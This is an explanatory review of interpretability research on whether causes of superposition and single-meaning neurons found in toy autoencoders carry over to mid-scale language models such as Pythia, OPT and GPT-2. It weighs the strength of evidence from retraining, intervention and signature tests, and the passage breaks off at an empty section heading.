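# Do the causes of specialised units found in toy models hold in mid-scale language models?

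## The question, the models and what counts as a test at scale

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the predictions improve. No engineer assigns jobs to the network's internal parts, but researchers have found that some parts do one narrow job. For example, a neuron may respond only to German text, or an attention head may copy a name from earlier in the sentence. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies these inner workings, has several explanations for this specialisation. Many come from very small networks on artificial data, where experimenters have traced it to sparse data (data in which any one property is usually absent), the activation function, the optimiser, the softmax step inside attention, or repetition in the text. The evidence is uneven on whether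 the same causes operate in mid-scale language models, which have roughly 100 million to 10 billion parameters.

### Inside a transformer

Almost all language models of this size are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a vector of *d* numbers for each one. That vector starts the residual stream: one running vector per token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer as

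$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h'),$$

leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the vector. Because layers only add, the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the layers below have written.

Attention carries information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head, at each position, computes a score for that position and every earlier one. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head adds a blend of the vectors from those positions, mixed in those proportions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately:

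$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2 .$$

Here σ is the activation function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It acts on each entry of its input separately, and each entry is a neuron.

The parameters are the entries of all these matrices, and "a 1B model" has about a billion of them. For small models this count is slightly misleading, because the lookup tables for tokens take up much of it. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a suite of models built for research of this kind, and its 70M model has only 19 million parameters outside those tables.

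Pretraining minimises the loss, the average of −log *p* over a huge body of text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. A loss of 2.3 gives a perplexity of about 10, the same as if the model always split its probability equally between ten tokens, including the correct one.

An optimiser does the adjusting. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a batch of text, computes for each parameter θᵢ the slope gᵢ of the loss, and steps downhill with one learning rate η for all parameters: θᵢ ← θᵢ − ηgᵢ. Adam keeps a running average mᵢ of each parameter's gradient and another, vᵢ, of its square. Apart from a correction in the early steps, its update is

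$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}.$$

If one parameter's gradient stays near 1 and another's near 0.001, SGD moves the first about a thousand times as far as the second, while Adam moves them about equally. Because Adam scales the update for each coordinate separately, it is a suspected cause of outlier features, the residual-stream coordinates whose values are much larger than the rest.

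### Why toy models, and what they leave open

A unit is any part of a network that one can single out, such as a neuron, a coordinate of the residual stream or an attention head. A specialised unit does one identifiable job or responds to one identifiable kind of input. Identifying the kind of input is hard because nobody has a list of the properties, or features, that a language model represents.

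Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Toy Models of Superposition* by defining the features themselves. Their input is a list of numbers, each representing one feature, and they set the probability that each number is zero. A tiny network compresses the list into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs it. Because they knew the true features, they could tell that the network began to represent more features than it had dimensions (superposition) when they increased the sparsity, and that it stopped doing so when they removed the activation function. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) notes that researchers who create synthetic text for small transformers want the same precise control over its statistics and structure.

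Experiments on toy models can identify what causes specialised units, but only in networks that have no practical use. Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition to carry over, along with the split between neurons with one meaning and neurons with several, but were much less sure about their results on geometry and the course of learning.

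Finding a kind of unit in a large model does not show that the cause found in the toy model produced it there. For example, neurons that respond to several unrelated things are common in language models, and superposition would produce them. But Barez and colleagues point out that the presence of such neurons does not show that superposition caused them, since Lecomte and colleagues got them in networks with enough neurons for every feature.

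### Three grades of evidence

Suppose a toy network of 100 neurons ends up with 80 single-purpose neurons when trained with some ingredient X and 10 when trained without it. A team wants to know whether X also makes neurons specialise in a language model with 1B parameters.

In a retraining test, the team could train the 1B model twice from scratch, with X and without it, on the same text in the same order. If the share of single-purpose neurons is 40% with X and 10% without, X matters at that size. Only this design changes the supposed cause and then checks whether the unit forms. It still does not show that X works by the route the toy model suggested. Removing X may also make the model worse overall, and worse models may have fewer specialised neurons for that reason alone, so a careful team would also compare the two models at equal loss. The difference could also come from the random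 seed, the number that fixes the starting parameters and the shuffling of the data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained extra copies of the smaller Pythia models that differed only in the seed. Most copies developed alike, but two of the ten at 410M had spikes in the loss and unusual final accuracy. A team that trains only one model with X and one without cannot rule out that one of them is a similar outlier.

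An intervention test starts from a finished model. If the proposed cause, X, still operates in that model, as an activation function does, researchers can alter it and measure the effect. If X was a property of the training text, they can no longer remove it. They can only switch off the specialised neurons and see which predictions get worse, which shows what the neurons do but gives little evidence about why training produced them. Barez and colleagues make this point about attention heads: removing a head from the final model shows that the behaviour depends on it at that checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), but not how the head arose. A null result is also weak evidence, because transformers often store the same information in several places.

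In a signature test, the team does not train or alter any models. It works out a pattern that the toy predicts, such as the specialised share rising with the amount of X, and looks for that pattern in released models. The test's value depends almost entirely on how surprising the pattern is. Any theory would fit the finding that some neurons specialise, whereas a jump at a particular amount of X would be hard to explain otherwise. Even then, the models with more X may differ in many other ways. Elhage and colleagues based their case for the toy's realism on evidence of this strength, namely that its predictions agreed with what people had already seen in real neurons. The measurement can also fail to identify the unit it is meant to find. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding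 token, and cautioned that the attention pattern alone does not establish a head's function.

Some experiments fall between these grades. Biderman and colleagues resumed training four Pythia models, from 70M to 6.9B parameters, from checkpoints 93% of the way through, using the same remaining text but with masculine pronouns swapped for feminine ones. Stereotyped answers fell at every size on one of their two bias benchmarks, and the 6.9B model went from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring anti-stereotyped ones. This method takes little compute and is well controlled, but it changes the data too late to test the origin of units. Many known circuits in Pythia appear between 2 and 10 billion tokens, within the first few per cent of training, as van der Wal and colleagues recount. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026), a study of how models learn to avoid unidiomatic phrasings,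 makes a similar distinction. Its own causal evidence came from fine-tuning finished models, and it describes the causal evidence from experiments that control the whole course of training as at least as broad.

### Four outcomes

In the toy model, X accounted for 70 points of specialisation. The finding persists if X has a similar effect in the larger model, and changes in strength if the effect grows or shrinks with size. It appears only past some size if bigger language models show the effect but small ones do not, even though the toy model did. It fails if a test able to detect the effect finds none.

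That last condition matters. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, followed up experiments on models below 100 million parameters that had found a benefit from Canon layers. These are a small addition to the transformer that mixes each token's vector with those of its three predecessors. In an earlier trial at 1.3B parameters and 100 billion tokens, the benefit was mostly lost in noise. With a trillion tokens or more, it reappeared in all four settings from 1.3B to 8B, and the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them on the average of 13 benchmarks. The earlier trial had made a finding that persists at scale look like one that fails. Canon layers are an architectural component, not a specialised unit, but the same lesson applies to tests of specialised units.

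The attention heads Trott studied vary in strength with model size. Across nine seeds each of Pythia 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, attention to the preceding token rose earlier and more steeply in the larger models, and reached a higher peak. Only the 160M and 410M models fall in the mid-scale range.

Apparent thresholds warrant the most suspicion. Biderman and colleagues found that, late in training, Pythia models of 2.8B and up did better on questions about terms that were frequent in their training text, a link largely absent in smaller models. But the smaller models could hardly do the tasks, so there was little accuracy for frequency to affect. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring can make a smooth improvement look like a jump. Barez and colleagues accept this explanation for some reported thresholds but reject it as a general one, because sharp changes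 also appear in continuous measures during single training runs. In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* the measured sensitivity rises smoothly from Pythia 160M to 12B.

### Size rarely changes alone

Suppose the share of single-purpose neurons is 20% in one lab's 1B model and 45% in another lab's 7B model. The 7B model may also have been trained with different code on ten times as much text from different sources. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap, so we can't tell how much of it is due to size. This problem is common. Biderman and colleagues note that researchers routinely treat the GPT-Neo models as a series, although the models differ in code, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and data.

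The 2023 Pythia suite contains models of eight sizes, all trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens of text in the same order, with the same batch size and the Adam optimiser. Each model has 154 public checkpoints. Researchers still use the suite. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses it as the controlled family and the newer OLMo-2 only as a separate check, because OLMo-2 differs in architecture, tokenizer, data, optimiser and schedule and so can't be treated as another size of Pythia.

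Figures from Biderman and colleagues show that Pythia does not hold everything fixed. The width per head is the model's width divided by its number of heads.

| Model | Layers | Width | Heads | Width per head | Learning rate (×10⁻⁴) | GPU-hours to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 64 | 10.0 | 510 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 | 6.0 | 1,030 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 3.0 | 2,540 |
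| 1.0B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 256 | 3.0 | 4,830 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 128 | 2.0 | 7,120 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 80 | 1.6 | 14,240 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 128 | 1.2 | 33,500 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 128 | 1.2 | 72,300 |

The learning rate falls as model size increases. Depth rises, drops at 1.0B, and then rises again. The 1.0B model is an odd case for counting specialised heads because it has eight very wide heads per layer, while the next smaller and larger models have sixteen narrower ones.

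Training every model on the same 300 billion tokens also gives small models far more training for their size, with over 4,000 tokens per parameter for the 70M model and 25 for the 12B. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy fell in the later part of training at every size they studied below 410M, most of all in the smallest models. Comparing final checkpoints therefore means comparing small models that are past their best with large ones that are still improving. Using an earlier checkpoint of the small model does not fully solve this problem, because a checkpoint from partway through a long run can be worse than a model trained only to that length. In *EvoLM* (2025), checkpoints at 20 and 40 billion tokens of a longer run performed worse than models trained to exactly those lengths with complete learning-rate schedules.

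Tuning is a subtler problem, and it affects toy experiments too. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) drew training settings at random and counted how many came close to the best achievable loss. At 4 million parameters 7.9% did, and at 134 million 28.1%. Small models are more sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. If X suits the one learning rate tried in the toy experiment, its effect may fade at scale for reasons unrelated to specialisation.

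### What retraining costs

A retraining test avoids most of these problems because the two arms differ only in X, but it requires at least two full training runs. At Pythia's rates, with one seed per arm, a pair of 410M models takes about 5,000 GPU-hours and a pair of 6.9B models about 67,000. Biderman and colleagues considered releasing several runs of each model but decided against it, estimating that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million. Van der Wal and colleagues also limited their extra seeds to models of up to 410M because of the cost.

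Hardware has improved since then, but training runs have grown longer. Allen-Zhu estimates that training one 8B model on a trillion tokens takes about 40,000 GPU-hours on newer chips, or $100,000, and varied the learning rate instead of repeating seeds. At that price, a modest design for X with two arms, three learning rates and three seeds would cost $1.8 million to test one ingredient at one model size. Barez and colleagues regard controlled changes to the training data as potentially the strongest evidence on how data shapes a model's abilities, but say that researchers seldom make them at realistic scale because of the cost. They single out as an exception three 6.9B models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on differently filtered text to find out whether filtering could keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a model.

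## Superposition: from a small autoencoder to language models

A language model's residual stream has a few thousand dimensions at most, but researchers have pulled far more features than that out of it. Superposition is the usual explanation, and the toy evidence for it comes from the compress-and-reconstruct network of Elhage and colleagues, a type known as an autoencoder. It has *n* input features, a smaller number *m* of hidden dimensions in its middle layer, and a single weight matrix W for both steps:

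$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b).$$

Column Wᵢ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature *i* in the middle layer. Its length is near 1 if the network represents the feature and near 0 if it drops it. The angles between columns show which features overlap. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, in which each feature has an importance Iᵢ that the experimenters chose:

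$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2 .$$

### Two features in one dimension

With two features and one hidden dimension, the network has three natural options. W = [1, 0] represents the first feature and drops the second, and W = [0, 1] does the reverse. W = [1, −1] represents the two features in opposite directions along the same line, so *h* = x₁ − x₂ and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). With these weights, the network reproduces the inputs (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8) exactly. It makes errors only when both features are active, for example turning (0.8, 0.5) into (0.3, 0).

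Whether sharing a dimension is better than dropping a feature depends on how often that happens. Let *p* = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and let both features be equally important. A network that drops a feature does best by always outputting that feature's average, which gives a loss equal to the feature's variance, *p*/3 − *p*²/4. Sharing the dimension gives a loss of *p*²/3 (with the weights above and no bias), which is lower whenever *p* is below 4/7.

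| Probability that a feature is active | Loss if one feature is dropped | Loss if the two share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.098 | 0.270 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

The boundary also depends on the features' relative importance. Suppose the second feature matters I times as much as the first. At *p* = 0.5, sharing the dimension gives the lowest loss only if I is between about 0.67 and 1.5, whereas at *p* = 0.1 the range is about 0.06 to 17.5. Outside those limits, the network uses the dimension for the more important feature and drops the other. The best solution changes abruptly where the loss curves cross, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change. They trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance, and the jump appeared in the trained networks as well as in the algebra.

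Without the ReLU, the input (0.8, 0) would come out as (0.8, −0.8), with a large false signal on the second feature. Smaller weights reduce the false signal but also shrink the true one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that every linear readout of two features from one dimension leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The total loss is therefore at least as large as if one feature were dropped entirely, so sharing the dimension has no benefit. With the ReLU, the unexplained share is about 5% at *p* = 0.1 and goes to zero as the features become rarer.

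### Five features in two dimensions

When Elhage and colleagues gave a network five equally important features and two dimensions, with each feature active 5% of the time, the five columns formed a regular pentagon, with neighbouring columns 72° apart. If the columns have length 1 and one feature is fully on, the five values before the bias and the ReLU are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The ReLU removes the two negative values, and a negative bias can remove the two small positive ones. With slightly longer columns (squared length 1.45) and a bias of −0.45, the output is exactly 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, but a feature with the value 0.5 comes out as 0.28. Trained networks have a weaker negative bias, which leaves a little of both errors: small positive outputs for inactive features and reduced outputs for partly active ones. The overall error stays small because, at this sparsity, about 90% of the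 inputs with any active features have only one.

To measure how much room a feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

where Ŵᵢ is the column scaled to length 1. A feature with its own dimension scores 1 and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2. In the pentagon each feature scores 1/(1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655), or 2/5, so five features use up exactly two dimensions. In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few such fractions, which correspond to triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues found this almost "too elegant to be true".

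### Using weight decay to set the degree of superposition

A language model's true features are unknown, so *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) looks for a consequence of superposition that is easier to observe. The loss of language models falls smoothly as they get bigger, a pattern called a scaling law. The paper examines whether superposition determines how fast loss falls as width grows.

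Their toy model is nearly the same autoencoder, with 1,000 features and a width *m* of 10 to 100. All features are equally important, but some are more frequent than others. The *i*-th most common feature is active with a probability proportional to 1/*i*^α, so a larger α makes the frequencies more unequal. On average, one feature is active per input.

Liu and colleagues added weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks the weights a little at each step, and varied it from −1 to 1. A negative value pushes every feature's vector towards length 1 instead of towards zero. With strong positive decay, the network represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions, which they call weak superposition. With negative or small decay, it represented nearly all 1,000 features, which they call strong superposition. This let them control the supposed cause while keeping the data and architecture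 the same.

Under weak superposition the loss comes from the dropped features. Suppose the network represents the *m* most common features perfectly and outputs the average for the rest. An active feature takes a value between 0 and 2 in this model, so a dropped feature costs (4/3)*pᵢ* − *pᵢ*². For rare features the second term is negligible, which gives

$$L \approx \tfrac{4}{3}\sum_{i>m} p_i \;\propto\; m^{-(\alpha-1)} \quad\text{for } \alpha>1 .$$

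The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do, and its exponent depends on the data. For α = 1, which is roughly right for words in natural language, the loss falls very slowly with width. The dropped features account for 61% of all activations in the data at a width of 10 and still account for 31% at a width of 100.

Under strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from overlap between their directions. If only feature *j* is active, output *i* receives a false signal proportional to Wᵢ·Wⱼ, so the squared error grows with (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)². For random directions in *m* dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/*m*. This is because the squares of a unit vector's components along any *m* perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/*m*, and the average is the same for random directions. Going from width 10 to width 100 should therefore cut the loss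 about tenfold, regardless of how often each feature occurs.

Liu and colleagues could not solve for the best weights, so this is an estimate, but their measurements supported it. The loss exponent stayed near 1 when the feature frequencies were fairly even and rose when they were very uneven. In bigger runs with 10,240 features, the exponent was 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three differently shaped frequency curves. The vectors of the common features were also spread more evenly than random vectors.

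In *Emergent phases of superposition*, a follow-up from the same group, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) narrowed the result. They trained the autoencoder on 10,000 equally frequent features, with 50 active at a time. Narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions but still dropped many, and their loss fell only slowly with width. The 1/*m* law held only above a critical width that grows roughly as E·ln(*n*/E), where E is the number of active features and *n* is the total number of features. For this autoencoder, the critical width is about 265, up to a constant factor. We don't know E or *n* for a language model, so we can't use the formula to determine which side of the threshold a given model is on.

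### The test on released language models

Liu and colleagues then studied four families of released models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. The models have from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters; many are mid-scale and several are much larger. The researchers examined the output matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary and turns the final residual-stream vector into a score for each token. They treated each token as a feature. The vocabularies have more than 50,000 tokens, while the models are at most a few thousand dimensions wide.

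No row had a length of zero in any of the models, so they concluded that all the models are in the strong regime. The average squared overlap between rows, after scaling them to length 1, was roughly 1/*m*. These data were "quite noisy" and they fitted no line to them. For the loss, they ran every model on four collections of text and fitted

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_0 ,$$

with the same C and exponent for all models and a separate constant L₀ for each pairing of model family and text collection. The constant stands for everything that width doesn't affect, including the unpredictability of language itself. That makes 18 fitted numbers in total, 16 of them constants. The exponent came out at 0.91 ± 0.04.

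They got a second estimate from Chinchilla, a series of models that DeepMind trained to measure how loss depends on model size and data. In these models, the parameter count N grows as width *m* to the power 2.52, and the part of the loss that depends on size falls as N to the power −0.35. That part of the loss therefore falls as *m* to the power −0.88 ± 0.06.

Liu and colleagues changed the weight decay in the toy model and saw the loss curve change, but they did not retrain any language model with a different weight decay. For language models they ran only a signature test, which found three matches between the strong regime and already trained models. Each match has other possible explanations.

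| Predicted under strong superposition | Found in language models | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Every token has a non-zero row | Yes, in all four families | Rows that start out random and never shrink to zero |
| Average squared overlap of 1/*m* | Roughly, with much noise | Random directions |
| Loss falls as 1/*m* | Exponents of 0.91 and 0.88 | Depth that grows with width; averaging of noise |

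### How much the match proves

The overlap result is the weakest of the three. Random directions already overlap by 1/*m*, so an untrained output matrix would pass this test. Some overlap is unavoidable, because 50,000 rows can't all be perpendicular in a space of a few thousand dimensions. In the toy model, Liu and colleagues could tell trained vectors from random ones by how evenly they were spread, but for the language models they compared only the average overlap with 1/*m*. The non-zero rows are slightly more informative, because a model in the weak regime would have shrunk the rows of rare tokens to almost nothing, and none of the models did.

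The loss exponent is better evidence. With word frequencies near α = 1, weak superposition predicts a much slower fall in loss than the one observed, so the measurement counts against it. But strong superposition isn't the only possible explanation. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier toy model in which the loss falls as 1/*m* because many parameters do the same job with independent noise, which averages out. They think that model is less relevant to language models because it assumes more parameters than the task needs.

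Depth is a bigger problem, because wider language models are usually deeper too. The parameter count grows roughly as width squared times depth, so the Chinchilla exponent of 2.52 implies that depth grows as about the square root of width. If the loss depended only on depth and fell as one over depth squared, it would look almost exactly like 1/*m*. Liu and colleagues address this by splitting the loss into a part due to width and a part due to depth. They argue that a well-designed model balances the two, so both should shrink at a similar rate, and that otherwise the width part may dominate. But both arguments depend on the width part falling as 1/*m*, which is the claim in question.

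Comparing existing models could partly separate the effects of width and depth. Pythia's 1.0B and 1.4B models have the same width but different depths. The fitted formula predicts the same loss for both on any given text, so any gap between them comes from something other than width. The 410M and 1.4B models differ in width but not in depth.

Tokens may also be the wrong features to measure. The output matrix is only the final step, and the layers before it represent the features that interpretability researchers care about, such as "this text is in French". Liu and colleagues call their mapping naive and say that the vocabulary size may only be a lower bound on the number of independent things in language. Shi and colleagues conclude that measurements on the output matrix do not identify what makes the loss scale in the rest of the network. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) instead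 uses gradients to measure overlap in how the whole network's output responds to its input.

Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not study why language models end up in the strong regime or how the loss scales with the amount of data. They point to nGPT, a transformer design that performs better than a standard transformer and holds hidden states and the rows of weight matrices at length 1, much like negative weight decay in the toy model. But nGPT was not a test of superposition, and they add that such changes may lower the loss by a constant factor without changing the exponent.

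A retraining test would train models of several sizes with different weight decay settings for the output matrix, then compare the loss-scaling exponent for each setting. Retraining the Pythia models from 160M to 1.4B with one seed and two weight decay settings would take about 31,000 GPU-hours at the rates in the table above. The test would show whether the degree of superposition among tokens changes how the loss scales, but not what happens in the middle layers.

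### Correlated features and the missing polytopes

The regular shapes are the part of the toy model that least resembles a language model, because they appear when features are independent of one another. Real features are not independent. For example, "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear in the same text. Elhage and colleagues had already tried small sets of correlated features. Their networks kept features that occur together perpendicular if there was room, and otherwise placed them side by side. If space was very tight, the networks used a single direction for the whole group.

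In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) kept the autoencoder but fed it data from Wikipedia text. Each input was a list of 10,000 ones and zeros recording which common words appeared in a passage. The features are therefore known, as in the original toy model, but their correlations are those of real language.

Overlap can help in this setting. If "December" and "Christmas" point in similar directions, each word adds some signal for the other, and that signal is often correct because the words tend to occur together. The network reconstructed "Beatles" very poorly when it was the only word in the input, but in 81% of the real passages that contained it, the surrounding words improved the reconstruction. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the signal for it.

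The arrangement of the directions changed accordingly. In a narrow network with 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning, and the clusters faded as the width grew to 800. The twelve months lay in a circle in calendar order. Researchers have found both patterns in real language models, but not the regular polytopes of the original toy model. That toy result does not carry over, plausibly because of correlation in the data.

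Weight decay also matters here, but its effect is different because the features are correlated. To keep 10,000 features apart and filter out the interference, the network needs a vector of about length 1 for each feature, so the squared weights add up to about 10,000. If it instead uses the correlations and keeps only the 200 directions in which the data vary most, the squared weights add up to 200. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it favours the second solution. When Prieto and colleagues added it to the network with 800 dimensions, the clusters came back. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, where the features were independent, strong weight decay made the network drop features. When features are correlated, it can also make the network group them, so it is hard to predict from either toy model how a retraining test on a language model would turn out.

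The ReLU is also less essential than the original toy model suggested. Prieto and colleagues could recover all twelve months almost perfectly with a linear readout, even though no month was perpendicular to the others. By their criterion, 4,073 words in the 800-dimensional network needed a non-linearity, while 522 of the most frequent words did not.

These results all come from an autoencoder. The link to language models is that two pictures look alike, so this is again a signature test. Prieto and colleagues also show that a circle is ambiguous evidence, because it can form without superposition. Networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) place numbers in a circle because the computation uses sines and cosines, even though the numbers are uncorrelated in the data.

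### Is superposition established in language models?

Liu and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as settled, but Barez and colleagues write in their survey that it "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact".

The main evidence in favour comes from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite each of a language model's activation vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They have recovered millions of directions from layers with only thousands of dimensions. Many of these directions respond to one recognisable thing, and changing some of them alters the model's behaviour in the expected way. Barez and colleagues object that such methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Shi and colleagues report a result that is more awkward for this evidence. They found that on several standard evaluations,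 sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones.

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are even weaker evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues show that a rotation can produce them. If two features are represented by perpendicular directions in two dimensions and both directions are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, although the directions still don't overlap. They therefore define superposition without mentioning neurons. Their definition requires that the feature directions overlap and that a single readout of a specified type can recover every feature to within a stated error. Researchers seldom check the second condition in language models, because doing so requires knowing the true features.

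Some apparent mixing may not involve unrelated concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, consider a neuron that fires for both "river bank" and "savings bank". It may just be responding to the word "bank", but a standard measure would count it as mixing two concepts. They compared MLP activations for pairs of sentences that shared a word but not its meaning, and for pairs that shared a meaning but not the word. They did this for 407 ambiguous words in nine models from 110M to 70B parameters.

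In every model, sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning, so the effect persists across the mid-scale range and beyond. Sparse autoencoders did not remove the overlap. In GPT-2 and Pythia 410M, between 18% and 36% of the dictionary features active on these words responded about equally to both senses, and a dictionary four times as large did no better on GPT-2.

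How much this confound inflates estimates of superposition is less clear. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard score for it in GPT-2, they reclassified only 6.5% to 10.4% of the neurons flagged as mixed, which they regard as a conservative lower bound. Because most of the neurons stayed flagged, the confound is a reason to distrust individual examples more than the overall pattern. It also applies to the output-matrix test, where "bank" has a single row for all its meanings.

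Overlap seems to affect the behaviour of working models. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of features in Pythia 70M and GPT-2 Small that have unrelated meanings but overlapping directions. Pushing a model's activations along one feature's direction made words related to the other more likely, and the effect grew with the overlap. Pairs found in both small models also had some influence in Llama and Gemma models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. That influence appeared for some types of feature but not others, and was only modestly greater than that of random choices.

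This intervention test supports the claim that features interfere with one another as the toy model predicts. Gong and colleagues also argue that the interference can't be an accident of training, since separately trained models share it. However, similar statistics in their training data could explain that. Elhage and colleagues found that correlations in the data strongly influence which features are grouped together, so models trained on similar text should form similar pairs. Some of the pairs may also be more related than they look. When Gong and colleagues asked a language model which of two pairs with equally dissimilar descriptions was more related, it picked the strongly overlapping pair over the weakly overlapping one 64% of the time.

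None of these tests varied sparsity, the cause singled out in the original autoencoder study. Liu and colleagues note only that a sentence contains far fewer words than the vocabulary, which should favour superposition. To test the effect of sparsity by retraining, researchers would have to change how often features occur in the text while keeping the rest of the data comparable. Without a list of the features, they could do this only for properties they can label in advance, such as the language of a passage or the presence of particular words.

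## Single-meaning neurons: sparsity, activation functions and chance

Superposition concerns directions, and the rotated pair of features from Shi and colleagues shows that a direction need not line up with any neuron, even when no features overlap. We therefore also need to explain why a single-meaning neuron has one feature on its axis and no others. Toy experiments point to the activation function, the initial weights and biases, and chance.

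### Why the neuron axes are special

In a layer without an activation function, the activation vector can be rotated and the rotation reversed in the next weight matrix without changing the output, so there is no reason for training to produce one set of axes rather than another. If an activation function acts on each entry separately, the next weight matrix can no longer undo an arbitrary rotation.

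In a layer of two ReLU neurons, feature A might point along (1, 1) and feature B along (1, −1). When both are on, the ReLU receives (2, 0) and outputs it unchanged. When B alone is on at double strength, the ReLU receives (2, −2) and also outputs (2, 0), so later layers cannot distinguish the two cases. If A instead uses only the first neuron and B only the second, the two cases give different outputs. This is why researchers call the neurons of an MLP a privileged basis, a set of axes that the network treats differently from other directions.

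Other incentives can be stronger than this one. When neurons are scarce, the benefit of sharing them may outweigh the confusion it causes. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) found more sharing in toy models with sparser inputs. This fits the superposition account, in which rare features seldom interfere with each other. But when neurons are plentiful, sparse data can also reduce sharing.

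### Equal loss, different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, built a network in which they could vary the number of neurons without touching anything else. A fixed random matrix compresses 512 features into 64 numbers, and the network has to recover all 512 using a single layer of neurons. On average eight features are active at a time. To score neuron *i*, they switched on one feature at a time and divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of all its responses:

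$$r_i = \frac{\max_j h_i(F_j)}{\sum_j \max(0,\,h_i(F_j))},$$

where Fⱼ is the input with only feature *j* on (they also added a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). A neuron that responds with 0.8 to one feature and 0.2 to another scores 0.8. They generally counted a neuron as single-meaning only above 0.999.

With 1,024 neurons, models trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of single-meaning neurons. At the highest of these rates, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one such neuron and five more had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features. The task and the loss therefore don't determine whether neurons have one meaning.

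The single-meaning neurons had moderately negative biases. As in the pentagon of five features, a negative bias silences small false signals from the other features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every bias near −1. At first no neuron fired and the network couldn't learn, but a little weight decay on the biases moved them towards zero until some neurons fired. The team switched the decay off for the second half of training. Nearly every feature then got its own neuron at every learning rate they tried, and the loss was about as good as before or better.

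They compared this with an L1 penalty, which adds the total size of the activations to the loss and so favours solutions with few active neurons. The best penalty produced about as many single-meaning neurons, but its loss on the task itself was slightly higher.

Sparse data favoured single-meaning neurons here. When Jermyn and colleagues made the features more frequent, the number of single-meaning neurons began to fall at about 16 active features per input, and almost none were left at about 128, twice the number of input dimensions. With so many features active at once, the network can't recover each one cleanly. Sparsity therefore makes dedicated neurons workable when there are enough neurons, although it also lets features share neurons with little interference when there are too few.

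The recipe was already less reliable on a harder toy task, in which the network had to output the absolute differences between two sets of features. Negative starting biases were not enough without a high learning rate or slower decay. Even the cleanest models on the original task kept a block of neurons that responded to most features, 65 with 64 input dimensions and 33 with 32. Jermyn and colleagues worked out that these neurons together compute a roughly linear correction to the output, so not every mixed neuron is a failure to separate features.

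### Chance collisions

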